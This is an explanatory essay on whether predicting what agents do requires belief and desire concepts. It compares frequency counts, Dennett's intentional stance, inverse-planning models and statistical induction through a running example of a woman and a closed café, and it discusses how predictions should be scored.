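# Whether predicting what agents will do requires concepts

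## The question and the terms it uses

Behaviour prediction means forecasting what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) will do. People do it when they cross a busy road, and economists, psychologists and software companies do it with data. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disagreed about what a good predictor needs. Many hold that it needs mental-state concepts. These are concepts of states of mind, such as belief and desire, that apply to many agents and combine with other concepts to yield new predictions. The capacity to attribute such states to others and use them to predict or explain behaviour is called theory of mind, or mindreading. Other researchers hold that records of past behaviour are enough, that a predictor can use its own mind as a model, or that enough computing power would make all of this unnecessary.

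People seem to make some everyday predictions without thinking about minds. Lavelle, in *Mindreading and Social Cognition*, gives the examples of a zebra crossing and a bus queue, where people anticipate what strangers will do from the protocol alone. The dispute is over how much behaviour can be predicted this way.

### Anna and the café

Anna has gone to the same café on 45 of the last 50 Saturdays, always in the morning. Today it is closed for repairs. In version A, nobody has told her. In version B, a friend texted her about it last night. In version C, the text went to her brother, who will not see her before noon. Will she turn up this morning?

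Statistical prediction uses only how often Anna came on past Saturdays, so it gives a 90% chance (45 in 50) in every version and assumes nothing about what goes on in her mind. A belief-desire reasoner infers that Anna wants her coffee and predicts that she will come in A and C, where she believes the café is open, and stay away in B, where she believes it is shut. In mental simulation, someone imagines being Anna, pretending to want the coffee and to have heard only what she has heard, and predicts that she will do what he would decide to do. In exhaustive simulation, a computer tracks her every neuron and everything that reaches her eyes and ears, and computes her physical state moment by moment to determine whether she walks to the café, without using the notion of belief. The term also covers storing every possible response in advance.

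The café is in the same condition in all three versions, and only the path of the news differs. Version C is included to expose predictors that rely on a shortcut. Suppose a predictor uses a behaviour rule, which links something observable directly to the next act, such as "if anyone sends a text about the closure, Anna stays at home." This rule gets A and B right and C wrong. A better rule mentions Anna's own phone, and a still better one allows for a flat battery or a poster on her way to the café. One of the disputed questions is whether the rule would ever stop needing such corrections.

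Versions A and C have the structure of the false-belief task, which Hans Wimmer and Josef Perner designed in 1983. In a common form described by Lavelle, a child watches a puppet hide chocolate in a drawer and leave. Another character then moves the chocolate to a cupboard, and an experimenter asks the child where the puppet will look for it. Two- and three-year-olds name the cupboard. From around their fourth birthday, children name the drawer, which is correct because the puppet, like Anna, acts on what it takes to be true.

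### Targets of prediction

Predicting what agents will do can mean predicting one person's next act ("Will Anna come today?"), a rate in a population ("What share of the regulars will come?"), or the response to a change that nobody has seen before ("What will they do if the café starts charging for seats?"). A method can do well on one of these questions and fail on the others.

A survey experiment by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, illustrates the difference between predicting individuals and predicting populations. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The team then had a language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the work) answer questions from the General Social Survey as each person would. A model set up like this is often called a digital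 twin. Simply predicting that everyone will give the sample's most common answer is right about individuals 59.3% of the time, but it is useless for describing the population because it shows no disagreement. Park and colleagues therefore scored individual answers separately from sample-level patterns such as the spread of opinion. The opposite failure is also possible, as when a café owner knows that nine in ten regulars will come but not which ones.

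Past acts and past rates may both fail to indicate what agents will do after a new change. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, compares a model that only forecasts which countries will escape poverty with one that identifies what causes development. Liang argues that the causal model is worth more because governments can use it to bring about development that would not otherwise have happened. A causal model in this sense represents what produces what, and it shows how outcomes change when somebody alters something.

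Researchers can also switch targets without noticing. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) discusses forecasts of how far a post will spread online. Researchers who watch a post for a while before forecasting do much better than those who forecast at the start, but they have changed the question from what makes a post succeed to which posts are already succeeding. In Anna's case, this would be like forecasting once she is already in sight of the café.

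### How to score a prediction

Raw accuracy means little without a lower and an upper benchmark to compare it with. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) notes that 55% accuracy is striking for forecasting a stock's movement from its past returns, but very weak for forecasting the Earth's movement from the positions and masses of the sun and planets.

A simple baseline goes below it. Always predicting that Anna will come would have been right on 90% of past Saturdays, so an elaborate program with 90% accuracy adds nothing. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited location 70% of the time, so the prediction "Jane will be at her usual spot today" does rather well. On the survey questions that Park and colleagues used, random guessing scored 35% and always choosing the most common answer scored 59.3%. A twin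 built from demographic facts alone scored 60.4%, only 1.1 percentage points above the most common answer. A twin built from the interview plus other survey answers scored 72.8%.

Above the score goes the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any predictor could reach on the given data, since people do not always repeat their own choices. When Park and colleagues put the same questions to the same people two weeks later, the answers matched 79.5% of the time. So 72.8% is closer to the top of the scale than it looks. Liang describes a measure called completeness, from Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, that puts a number on this:

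completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The richer twin closes about 67% of the gap (13.5 of 20.2 points) between the baseline of always predicting the most common answer and the retest, which stands in for the best achievable result. The demographic twin closes about 5%.

Retest agreement only approximates the ceiling, though. Suppose Anna decides afresh each Saturday, with a 90% chance of going. Two of her Saturdays then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, but the forecast "she will come" is right 90% of the time. Agreement with oneself can therefore be lower than the true ceiling, in which case 67% overstates how well the twin does. (Memory of the earlier answers would raise agreement.) In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found that the usual estimates of the ceiling are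 too low in various settings. They studied brain recordings rather than choices, but the warning seems worth applying here too. Some researchers give a range instead. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), each model had to make one prediction for everyone who saw the same faces. The researchers averaged people's rankings and scored that average against each person, including the person's own judgements in the average for an upper bound and excluding them for a lower one.

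The ceiling on a statistical predictor's accuracy also depends on its inputs. Liang points out that a model may fall short because it misses a pattern in what the researchers measured, or because they did not measure the right things. A predictor that receives only the day of the week can predict what Anna will do with at most 90% accuracy. If it also receives a record of who got which message, the ceiling may rise. Reaching the ceiling therefore does not show that the concept of belief is useless for prediction, because the data may leave out the facts to which the concept would apply.

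For quantities such as a personality score, researchers often report correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. On personality traits, Park and colleagues report 0.73 for the demographic twins, 0.86 for the richer ones and 0.95 for people's own retest. Correlation doesn't measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, so a forecaster who puts everyone ten points too high can still score 1. The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. Hofman and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to one set of Twitter data and scored it in several defensible ways. A researcher could have called the predictions extremely accurate on one measure, while another left 60% of the variance unexplained.

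Many predictors give probabilities, and a common score for these is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. Log loss is measured in nats, and a lower score is better.

- Forecast 90% that Anna comes, and she comes: −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11.
- Forecast 90% that Anna comes, and she stays away: −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

Over her 50 Saturdays, the 90% forecaster averages about 0.33. A forecaster who gives two options equal probability averages ln 2, about 0.69, and one who does the same with *k* options averages ln *k*. A forecaster who says 99% every week averages 0.47, worse than the 90% forecaster, although both favor the correct option on the same 45 Saturdays.

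An average score hardly reflects the ability that the argument is about when most of the test cases are ordinary Saturdays. Suppose a closure that Anna has heard about happens on one Saturday in 50. On that day, a belief-desire reasoner who lowers the forecast to 5% has a loss of 0.05, compared with 2.30 for the frequency count, but the average loss over all 50 Saturdays improves by only about 0.045.

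### In and out of distribution

Flexible algorithms can memorise the quirks of the data they learn from, so researchers fit them on one part of the data and test them on another. An algorithm that predicts what Anna will do might learn from 40 Saturdays and be tested on the remaining ten, which are new to it but the same sort of day. A case is out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from those the predictor learned from. Today, with the café closed, is such a case if the café never closed during the 50 weeks.

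Such differences come in several forms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "covariate shift" for a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the link between input and outcome the same. For example, a wet winter brings more rainy Saturdays, but Anna reacts to rain as she always has. Under concept shift, the link itself changes. If Anna gives up coffee, the same sunny Saturday now leads to a different outcome. ("Concept" here means only the rule from inputs to outcomes.) *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion and then became slang for something good. A program that learned the old link makes mistakes even though its input shows no sign of a problem.

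*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) shows how much ordinary testing can hide about differences between models. Behavioural foundation models are large models that learn from records of behaviour in many tasks and then predict choices in others. Oh and Gobet built theirs by training language models on 10.7 million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. Eight models of different sizes scored within 0.028 nats of one another on new participants in familiar experiments, but their scores spanned 0.244 nats on eighteen unfamiliar experiments.

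Whether a case differs "in kind" depends partly on how one describes it. Anna's situation may be new if it is described as "the café is closed", but she has probably met it many times, in shops and at stations, if it is described as "she has heard that the place she wants to go to cannot serve her". A predictor that represents the case in the more general way can draw on evidence from those earlier occasions. Concepts are relevant because they allow a predictor to represent cases in this way.

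### What counts as having a concept

People who ask whether prediction requires concepts often mean different things by the word. It has at least three strengths.

In the weakest sense of the word, a concept is an inner state that tracks a feature of the world. Shea's *Concepts* (2024) reports that researchers who study animals often use the word this way, and ask only whether an animal's responses generalise across a category. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses "conceptual understanding" for a language model's ability to recognise and track the same thing through different descriptions. Many philosophers would not call such states concepts. Shea points out that English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as separate categories without needing any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. The literature on nonconceptual content,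 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) surveys, starts from the idea that a creature can represent the world in ways for which it has no concepts.

In the tracking sense of "concept", the claim that prediction requires concepts is almost trivially true. If a predictor treats version B differently from version C, its internal state must differ between the two. But a switch that flips when a text reaches Anna's phone would meet that requirement.

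In a more demanding sense, concepts must recombine freely. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed this requirement in 1982 as the generality constraint. In Shea's example, anyone who has the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think that Anji loves Bryce, that Bryce loves Anji, and so on for every other individual they have a concept of. Likewise, someone who can think that Anna believes the café is open can think that her brother believes it, or that Anna believes the bakery is open. Mental-state concepts are recombinable by definition. Philosophers disagree about how free the recombination must be. *The generality of particular thought* opposes the strong form of Evans's constraint and defends a weaker one. The philosopher Quilty-Dunn goes further and holds that concepts are representations of a certain sort, which in principle require no particular mental abilities.

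If concepts are representations that can be recombined, the claim that prediction requires them could be false. A lookup table that stores the best forecast for each situation on a fixed list needs no recombination, but it fails when new situations keep arriving. Defenders of the claim must show that only recombinable representations can handle those new situations, and opponents must produce an alternative that also can.

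In the strictest sense of the word, a concept is something a human would recognise and could state. Children seem to meet this standard for the concept of belief between the ages of three and four, as Shea notes in the same entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The standard is too strict for human thought in general, since people apparently have concepts for which they lack a word. It is also hard to test for. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of haikus, which someone who understands the concept should be able to define, write, and tell apart from other poems. A few questions are enough to test people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, but a machine that misunderstands in ways no human would might pass the same exam. If "concept" is used in this sense, a single program that predicted people well in new situations,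 using categories nobody could name, would refute the claim that prediction requires concepts, but not the claim about recombination.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes a further disagreement, in which some philosophers identify concepts with mental representations and others with abilities. If having the concept of belief is an ability, a predictor that handles Anna's three versions, and enough variations on them, has it. If the concept is a representation, correct forecasts are at most evidence that the predictor has it, and somebody has to examine the mechanism.

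The predictor's concepts are also separate from what is in the head of the agent it predicts. The same encyclopedia entry gives Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. It can make sense to predict the computer by supposing that it thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content. Dennett calls this way of predicting a system, by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, the intentional stance. The person predicting the computer uses the concept of belief, whatever the computer contains.

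### Predicting and explaining

Predicting means saying in advance what will happen or how probable it is. Explaining means giving the reason it happens. If Anna overslept on one of the five Saturdays she missed, that explains her absence, though nobody could have forecast it on the Friday. The frequency count forecasts well but gives no reason. Hofman and colleagues point out more generally that people can make sense afterwards of things they could not have predicted, and can predict successfully with models that nobody can interpret.

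Much of the older philosophical literature did not separate prediction from explanation. Lavelle traces this habit to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's model, in which an explanation is a deduction from general laws and particular facts. Anyone who had the same deduction earlier could have used it as a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes this symmetry as a standard assumption of theory-theory, the view that our everyday understanding of minds is a kind of theory. Lavelle observes, however, that an animal that can tell another is about to attack benefits from fleeing whether or not it knows why, and the philosopher Kristin Andrews has argued at length for separating the two skills. Oh and Gobet accept the separation for their own models, which they say explain nothing about how a choice comes about. They value the models as estimates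 of the noise ceiling, which shows how much a proper theory could still improve.

So an argument for using concepts to explain what agents do is not yet an argument for using them to predict it. Even if Anna's beliefs better explain why she stayed at home in version B, a forecaster may still reach the same answer without mentioning them. Explanation and prediction are most closely related when something changes. Someone who knows that Anna stayed at home because she read the text can also say what she would have done if it had not arrived. That takes a causal model, and it is an open question whether the model has to include what Anna believes or could link the text directly to her staying at home.

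## The case for belief and desire concepts

Defenders of mental-state concepts hold that a causal model of Anna has to include what she believes, because a text, a poster and a remark from her brother would all keep her at home by changing the same belief, that the café is open. Philosophers first developed this idea as a description of what people do every day, and computational psychologists have since turned it into formulas that give numerical forecasts.

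### Dennett's intentional strategy

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the intentional stance with the example of a chess computer. The best machines had already become too complex for even their designers to predict their moves from their circuits or programs. The practical method is to work out the best move, given the rules, the goal of winning and the information the machine has, and to expect that move.

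Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set the method out in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett offers a rule for the second step that doesn't require already knowing the agent's mind. The predictor assumes that the agent knows every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Anna has been to the café 45 times, so she knows where it is and when it opens. She could easily have counted its chairs, but she probably doesn't know how many there are because the number doesn't matter to her.

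This rule credits people with slightly too many beliefs, since they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs. Dennett traces false beliefs back to true ones. In version A, Anna wrongly believes the café is open today because she rightly believes that it was open on all those other Saturdays and that nobody has told her of a change. Dennett guesses that fewer than a tenth of a person's beliefs need this kind of special history.

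To attribute desires, the predictor starts with those nearly everyone has, such as desires for food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the agent thinks will bring these about. Listening to what people say lets the predictor attribute much more specific desires. Nobody could tell from a diner's silent behaviour that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelet and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy.

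The last step works only because of the first. In an example from Dennett's earlier paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, and anyone watching can predict that it will go toward the cheese. The observer can't predict this from the mouse's belief that there is a cat on the left without also assuming that the mouse will draw the obvious conclusion. Otherwise, the mouse might do something utterly stupid. The predictor therefore starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate as the agent makes mistakes.

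Observers also have to assign beliefs and desires together. They can infer that a man standing under a tree probably believes it is raining, but only if they assume he wants to stay dry. Dennett uses this example to explain why nobody has managed to define a belief by the behaviour that goes with it.

### Concepts that belong to a theory

Dennett describes how to use the concepts of belief and desire, and theory-theory adds an account of what gives those concepts their meaning. Its subject is folk psychology, the everyday practice of understanding people through their beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the view to a story that Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956. In the story, our imaginary ancestors talk only about outward behaviour until one of them, Jones, suggests that people also have inner episodes, which he models on speech. He introduces these episodes, or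 thoughts, to explain what people do even when they say nothing, much as a physicist introduces particles that nobody can see.

David Lewis later described how words such as "belief" could get their meaning from a theory of this kind. For Lewis, the theory consists of all the platitudes about the mind that everyone accepts, such as that people tend to believe what they see, and a belief is whatever plays the role that these platitudes give to beliefs. On this account, nobody can have the concept of belief on its own, because having it means grasping how beliefs depend on perception and combine with desires to produce acts.

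Paul Churchland wrote out some of the laws in his 1981 article "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes". One is roughly that if someone wants *p*, believes that doing *q* will bring *p* about, and is able to do *q*, then they will do *q*, unless they have a conflicting desire or know a way they like better. This law covers both Anna, who wants coffee, and a minister who wants to win an election. Churchland compared such laws to those of physics, because a proposition fills the gap in "believes that …" just as a number fills the gap in "has a mass of … kilograms".

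Theory-theorists disagree about where the theory comes from. Jerry Fodor placed it in a module, a specialised mental mechanism with little access to the rest of what a person knows. (He also disagreed with Lewis about meaning, holding that special mechanisms tie the concept of belief directly to actual beliefs.) Alison Gopnik and others think children build the theory from evidence, much as scientists do. Both sides agree that people predict an act by combining a belief with a desire under general principles.

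### Inverse planning

Laws like Churchland's don't give probabilities. Inverse planning, a method that Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and others developed, does. It starts with a rule for how an agent chooses, known as softmax:

P(act) = exp(β × expected utility of the act) / sum of exp(β × expected utility) over all available acts

An act's expected utility is the average value the agent puts on its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent believes each one to be. The values represent the agent's desires, and the probabilities represent its beliefs. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) explain that the parameter β sets how predictable the agent is. When β is zero, every act is equally likely, and as β grows, the agent more reliably takes the act with the highest expected utility.

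Suppose that Anna values a visit to the open café at 3, a wasted walk to the closed café at −1 and a morning at home at 1, and that β is 1.1. In versions A and C she is certain that the café is open, so going has an expected utility of 3:

P(go) = exp(1.1 × 3) / [exp(1.1 × 3) + exp(1.1 × 1)] ≈ 0.90

In version B the text has left her with a belief of only 0.05 that the café is open. The expected utility of going is now 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (−1), or −0.8:

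P(go) = exp(1.1 × −0.8) / [exp(1.1 × −0.8) + exp(1.1 × 1)] ≈ 0.12

The frequency count stays at 0.90.

The calculation still uses Anna's record, because β is set at 1.1 to make the forecast for an ordinary Saturday 45 in 50. But the value of −1 can't come from her record, since she has never found the café closed. If she enjoyed the walk and a closed café were worth 0 to her, the forecast for version B would be 0.28. The forecast drops in version B as long as she prefers an open café to a closed one, but the size of the drop depends partly on the guessed value of a closed café.

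The same model can also run backwards, from an act to the mental state behind it, which is where inverse planning gets its name. This takes Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | act) ∝ P(act | mental state) × P(mental state)

Suppose an observer knows that Anna's friend meant to text her, and puts the probability that Anna got the text at 0.50. Anna then stays at home. She had a 0.88 chance of doing so if she got the text and a 0.10 chance if she didn't, so the probability that she got it rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.10), or about 0.90.

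The observer can use this result to forecast next Saturday by averaging over what Anna might believe. Suppose Anna hears nothing more before then, and the friend's text, if it was sent, said that the repairs would take two weeks. The chance that she goes is then 0.90 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.90, or about 0.20. The frequency count, now 45 in 51 instead of 45 in 50, gives 0.88.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended the model to include what the agent can see. At each step, their version works out what is in the agent's line of sight, updates the agent's beliefs, and applies the choice rule. In their main example, a student leaves the office for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner,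 finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he most wanted the Mexican truck, which never appears in the scene, and that he thought it might be behind the building. The model reaches the same conclusion because no other combination of belief and desire makes the detour worth the effort.

### Inverse planning against simpler cues

The experiments compared the models with people's judgements about an agent's mind, so they test whether human observers reason this way. They don't directly test whether this reasoning accurately predicts what agents do.

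In the 2009 study, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was at various points. The best inverse-planning model had a correlation of 0.97 with their ratings. A simple rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, had a correlation of 0.96. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the simple rule.

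The rule did almost as well as the model because most paths were easy to interpret. It failed when the dot's latest steps fitted two goals equally well. In some mazes the dot walked around a wall despite a gap that offered a shortcut to goal B. People remembered this and rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave the two about equal odds. But the concept of a goal was not enough by itself to beat the rule. An inverse-planning model in which the dot could never change its goal scored only 0.82 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second.

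These mazes had no place for false beliefs, since the model assumed that the dot knew the whole layout. The 2017 study tested beliefs as well. In its first experiment, 16 people watched food-truck scenes and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally expected to find behind the building. In the second, 176 people saw only the path of someone searching for a favourite food cart, and had to work out where the three carts were. The researchers also tested two reduced versions of their own model, and a rival that went straight from the agent's movements to a rating. The correlations with people's ratings were as follows:

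| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent's beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues did as well as the full model on beliefs, although most of their predictions fell into two tight clusters. They did much worse on the other two tasks. They also had to be refitted for each experiment, with 10 adjustable weights in the first and 48 in the second. The reduced versions of the full model did worse on all three tasks. Removing false beliefs from the model also made its judgements of desire worse, as one would expect if people work out beliefs and desires together.

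These results have two limitations. The competing cue-based model was a weighted sum of a few features that the researchers had picked, and a large network trained on many thousands of paths would be harder to beat. Baker and colleagues also left out five of the 78 scenes in the first experiment because the agent's path did not make sense for a rational agent, and a model that assumes rationality would be most likely to fail on those scenes.

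### A few concepts for many situations

The main argument for belief and desire concepts is that a small number of them let us predict what agents will do in indefinitely many situations, including ones with no precedent. Dennett asks what would happen if the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Although there are no past cases to draw on, anyone can predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve the Secretary of his duties, that reporters would write about it, and that readers of the editorials would write letters to the editors.

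In a more ordinary example, a listener hears Mrs Gardner say on the phone that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and should pick up a bottle of wine. Without knowing anything about the route or the traffic, the listener can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. Dennett calls such regularities real patterns. He argues that even Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would miss them if they did not think of people as having beliefs and desires.

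Dennett also argues that predictions which seem to avoid these concepts often depend on them. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals in boxes where pressing a bar was almost the only useful thing to do, and looked for laws that linked stimuli to responses. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps forward and press the bar with its nose, and someone moves the bar an inch further away. If the law concerned bodily movements, the mouse would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. But everyone expects it to take a fifth step, because it wants the food and can see where the bar is.

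One could rewrite the law in terms of results, such as "presses the button under the longer line". But then a man trained to do this should be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. Dennett predicts that he will instead choose the line he believes is longer. Dennett offers these as thought experiments and reports no data, but few people would doubt his prediction.

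The formal models also apply to new cases. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used an early version to predict what an agent in a simple animated world would do in new situations, or when its movements were constrained differently. The calculation for Anna extends just as easily. If she hears a rumour about the repairs and half believes it, going has an expected utility of 1, the same as staying at home, so the forecast is 0.50. The only new data needed about Anna is her reaction to the rumour.

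If belief and desire concepts apply this widely, they might apply to everything. Dennett applies the intentional stance to thermostats, and he points out that we could even use it to predict that a lectern will stay where it is, by supposing that it wants to. He rules the lectern out because we learn nothing new from supposing this.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one rule covers everything it does, so there is no reason to mention what it wants. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes have no stimulus or movement in common, but in each one the animal does something likely to get it food in surroundings like these. This justifies using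 the concepts of wanting and believing, which allow predictions such as "it will go after that rabbit somehow". Anna easily passes this test, but the thermostat does not.

The argument from reach has limits that its defenders admit. As Dennett says, the strategy cannot predict the exact trades of a stockbroker or the exact words of a politician. In chess it usually narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. It also depends on correct information about what the agent knows. A predictor who wrongly thinks that the text in version C reached Anna will forecast 0.12 and have a log loss of about 2.1 when she turns up, compared with only 0.11 for the frequency count. Finally, the argument shows that belief and desire concepts are sufficient for this kind of reach, at least in many cases, but not that they are necessary.

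### Whether people are rational enough

One objection is that people often aren't rational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, gives the example of an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends the spacecraft into a spin. The computer may have been down and he made a mistake working out the setting by hand, or he may have seen an asteroid through the window but forgotten to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither makes sense for an ideally rational agent, who would believe everything that follows from his other beliefs.

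Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. In the first, which Stich calls the hard line, Dennett plays down the gap between real people and ideal agents. He says that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person missed some information or wanted something else, and only later question their rationality. Stich answers with the example of a boy who gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand. We would naturally assume that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

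Dennett also argues that evolution will have produced creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. But false beliefs can be useful. An animal that gets sick from one food and then treats every similar food as poisonous will be wrong about most of them, but may live longer because of it.

The second reply, the soft line, starts with an ideal agent and then adds particular weaknesses, such as a poor memory. Dennett grants that people learn a good deal from experience about how others think, but insists that this knowledge rests on a framework of rationality. Stich likes this reply better, but would drop the ideal. He doubts that anyone knows what an agent ought to believe, for example whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices. On his account, we measure other people against ourselves. We understand a slip in arithmetic because we make such slips too. But if a safety worker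 sees the red light, remembers that it means he must evacuate the building, and says that it never occurred to him to do so, we are baffled and start looking for a hidden motive.

Stich's objection seriously weakens the claim that prediction requires ideal rationality, but it doesn't undermine the concepts of belief and desire. His explanation of the astronaut's mistake is itself about what the astronaut believed. The difficulty for defenders of these concepts is that they need to know how people go wrong, and they have to learn much of this by observing people. Dennett conceded in 1971 that predictions become more cumbersome as the list of imperfections grows, until the predictor stops assuming rationality and relies on what is known of the system's design.

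The softmax rule solves only part of this problem. It allows for mistakes and makes serious ones rarer than minor ones, but it cannot represent systematic mistakes, such as those of a boy who always forgets to carry the one. Baker and his co-authors suggest in their 2017 paper that the assumption of rationality works well for people walking towards food because humans may plan such movements efficiently. In other situations, they say, people may overestimate how rational others are. If so, a model could closely match people's predictions and make the same errors.

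### Whether folk psychology is a stagnant theory

Churchland agreed with the theory-theorists that folk psychology is a theory, but argued in the same 1981 article that it is radically false. He thought that a mature neuroscience would replace it, and that people would then conclude that beliefs and desires do not exist, as they have concluded about other things they once believed in. This position is called eliminative materialism.

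He gave three reasons for it. Folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how someone catches a ball on the run. It has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and people now use it to explain fewer things, since they no longer attribute desires to the wind and the sea. It also fits badly with what the other sciences have found about human beings.

In "Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay" (1985), Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied that folk psychology has not stood still. They pointed out that people now readily explain behaviour by unconscious beliefs and motives, which earlier generations did not. Stich supplies further evidence against stagnation, although he was making a different point. He describes a growing body of research on errors in human reasoning, and notes that almost all of it uses the vocabulary of folk psychology. Inverse planning, a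 later example of the same kind, derives correlations and probabilities from the old idea that people do what they think will get them what they want.

The complaint about sleep and memory matters less for prediction than for explanation. A theory can fail to explain why people sleep and still be the best way to predict whether Anna will come to the café. Catching a ball is a better example for Churchland because it is an action. The concepts of belief and desire let us predict that a fielder will run for the ball, but they are little help in predicting his path.

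The poor fit with neuroscience threatens some defenders more than others. Stich thinks beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, and he accepts that beliefs would not exist if the brain turned out not to be organised in the right way. Dennett's strategy involves no claim about how the brain works, so this discovery would not undermine it. In either case, the forecasts for Anna would be as accurate as before.

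The case for replacing folk psychology as a means of prediction therefore depends on whether something else predicts better. In 1981 Churchland knew of no rival that could forecast what Anna does on Saturday, though he expected neuroscience to provide one eventually. The strongest rivals so far have come from statistics and machine learning, and they learn from records of what people do.

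## The case for statistical regularities

The philosopher Kristin Andrews argued in *Knowing mental states* (2003) that ordinary people mostly predict one another by statistical induction, that is, by expecting past patterns of behavior to continue. On this view, people turn to beliefs and desires when they want to explain an act.

### How people predict one another

Andrews (2007), in *It's in your nature*, gives the example of a student who has said he will come at 3 p.m. for a make-up exam. Andrews expects him then without considering his motives, because people generally do what they say they will. Beliefs and desires also aren't always enough to predict what someone will do. If Fred believes there is a tiger in front of him and doesn't want it to eat him, he might run, back away slowly or freeze.

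A critic could object that Andrews has to attribute a belief to the student just to understand what he said. Andrews replies that a girl who cannot yet pass the false-belief task still knows her father is about to chase her when he says so. She has to recognise that her father, unlike a tape recorder playing the same words, is an agent, but she doesn't have to work out what he believes. This reply is more convincing for belief than for desire, because children already talk about what people want by the age of two.

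People also predict behaviour from stereotypes, moods, social norms and personality traits. Traits matter most to Andrews's argument, because calling Sue generous might just be shorthand for saying that she wants to help others and believes that giving money will do it. Andrews replies that attributing beliefs and predicting from traits are separate skills. Children can talk about beliefs at about three and a half but don't use traits to predict behaviour until they are at school. Some autistic children who can't attribute beliefs have learned from therapists to label a smiling person "happy" and then to expect hugs and laughter.

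However, a link between smiles and hugs that a child has learned in therapy may be rather different from the ordinary idea of a generous person. Westra (2020) argues in *Folk personality psychology* that people normally understand traits as dispositions of the mind, so predicting from traits still involves thinking about minds. Ghijsen (2019) raises a related problem in *Traits, beliefs and dispositions in a pluralistic folk psychology*, which is that some of these methods may work only if the predictor tacitly attributes beliefs and desires as well. For instance, Sue's generosity won't lead her to give to an appeal she hasn't heard of.

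Traits are also a weaker guide than people think. In a study of theology students that Andrews cites, the more rushed the students were, the less willing they were to help someone in need. Predictions from traits mostly succeed because people tend to see one another in the same settings. Someone who knows Sue only from the office will predict her well there but may be wrong about her on a road trip. Andrews thinks the best guide in an unfamiliar setting is what other people have done in similar ones. She cites a finding that people would predict even their own behaviour more accurately if they used the base rate, the share of people in their situation who act in a given way. Since most of us know our own beliefs and desires better than anyone else's, this is strong evidence for the statistical side.

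Andrews is a pluralist. She thinks people predict each other in many ways, including by reasoning about beliefs and desires, rather than all relying on one statistical method. In *Introduction to Folk Psychology* (2020), Andrews, Spaulding and Westra add that people think about each other's minds for many social purposes besides prediction and explanation.

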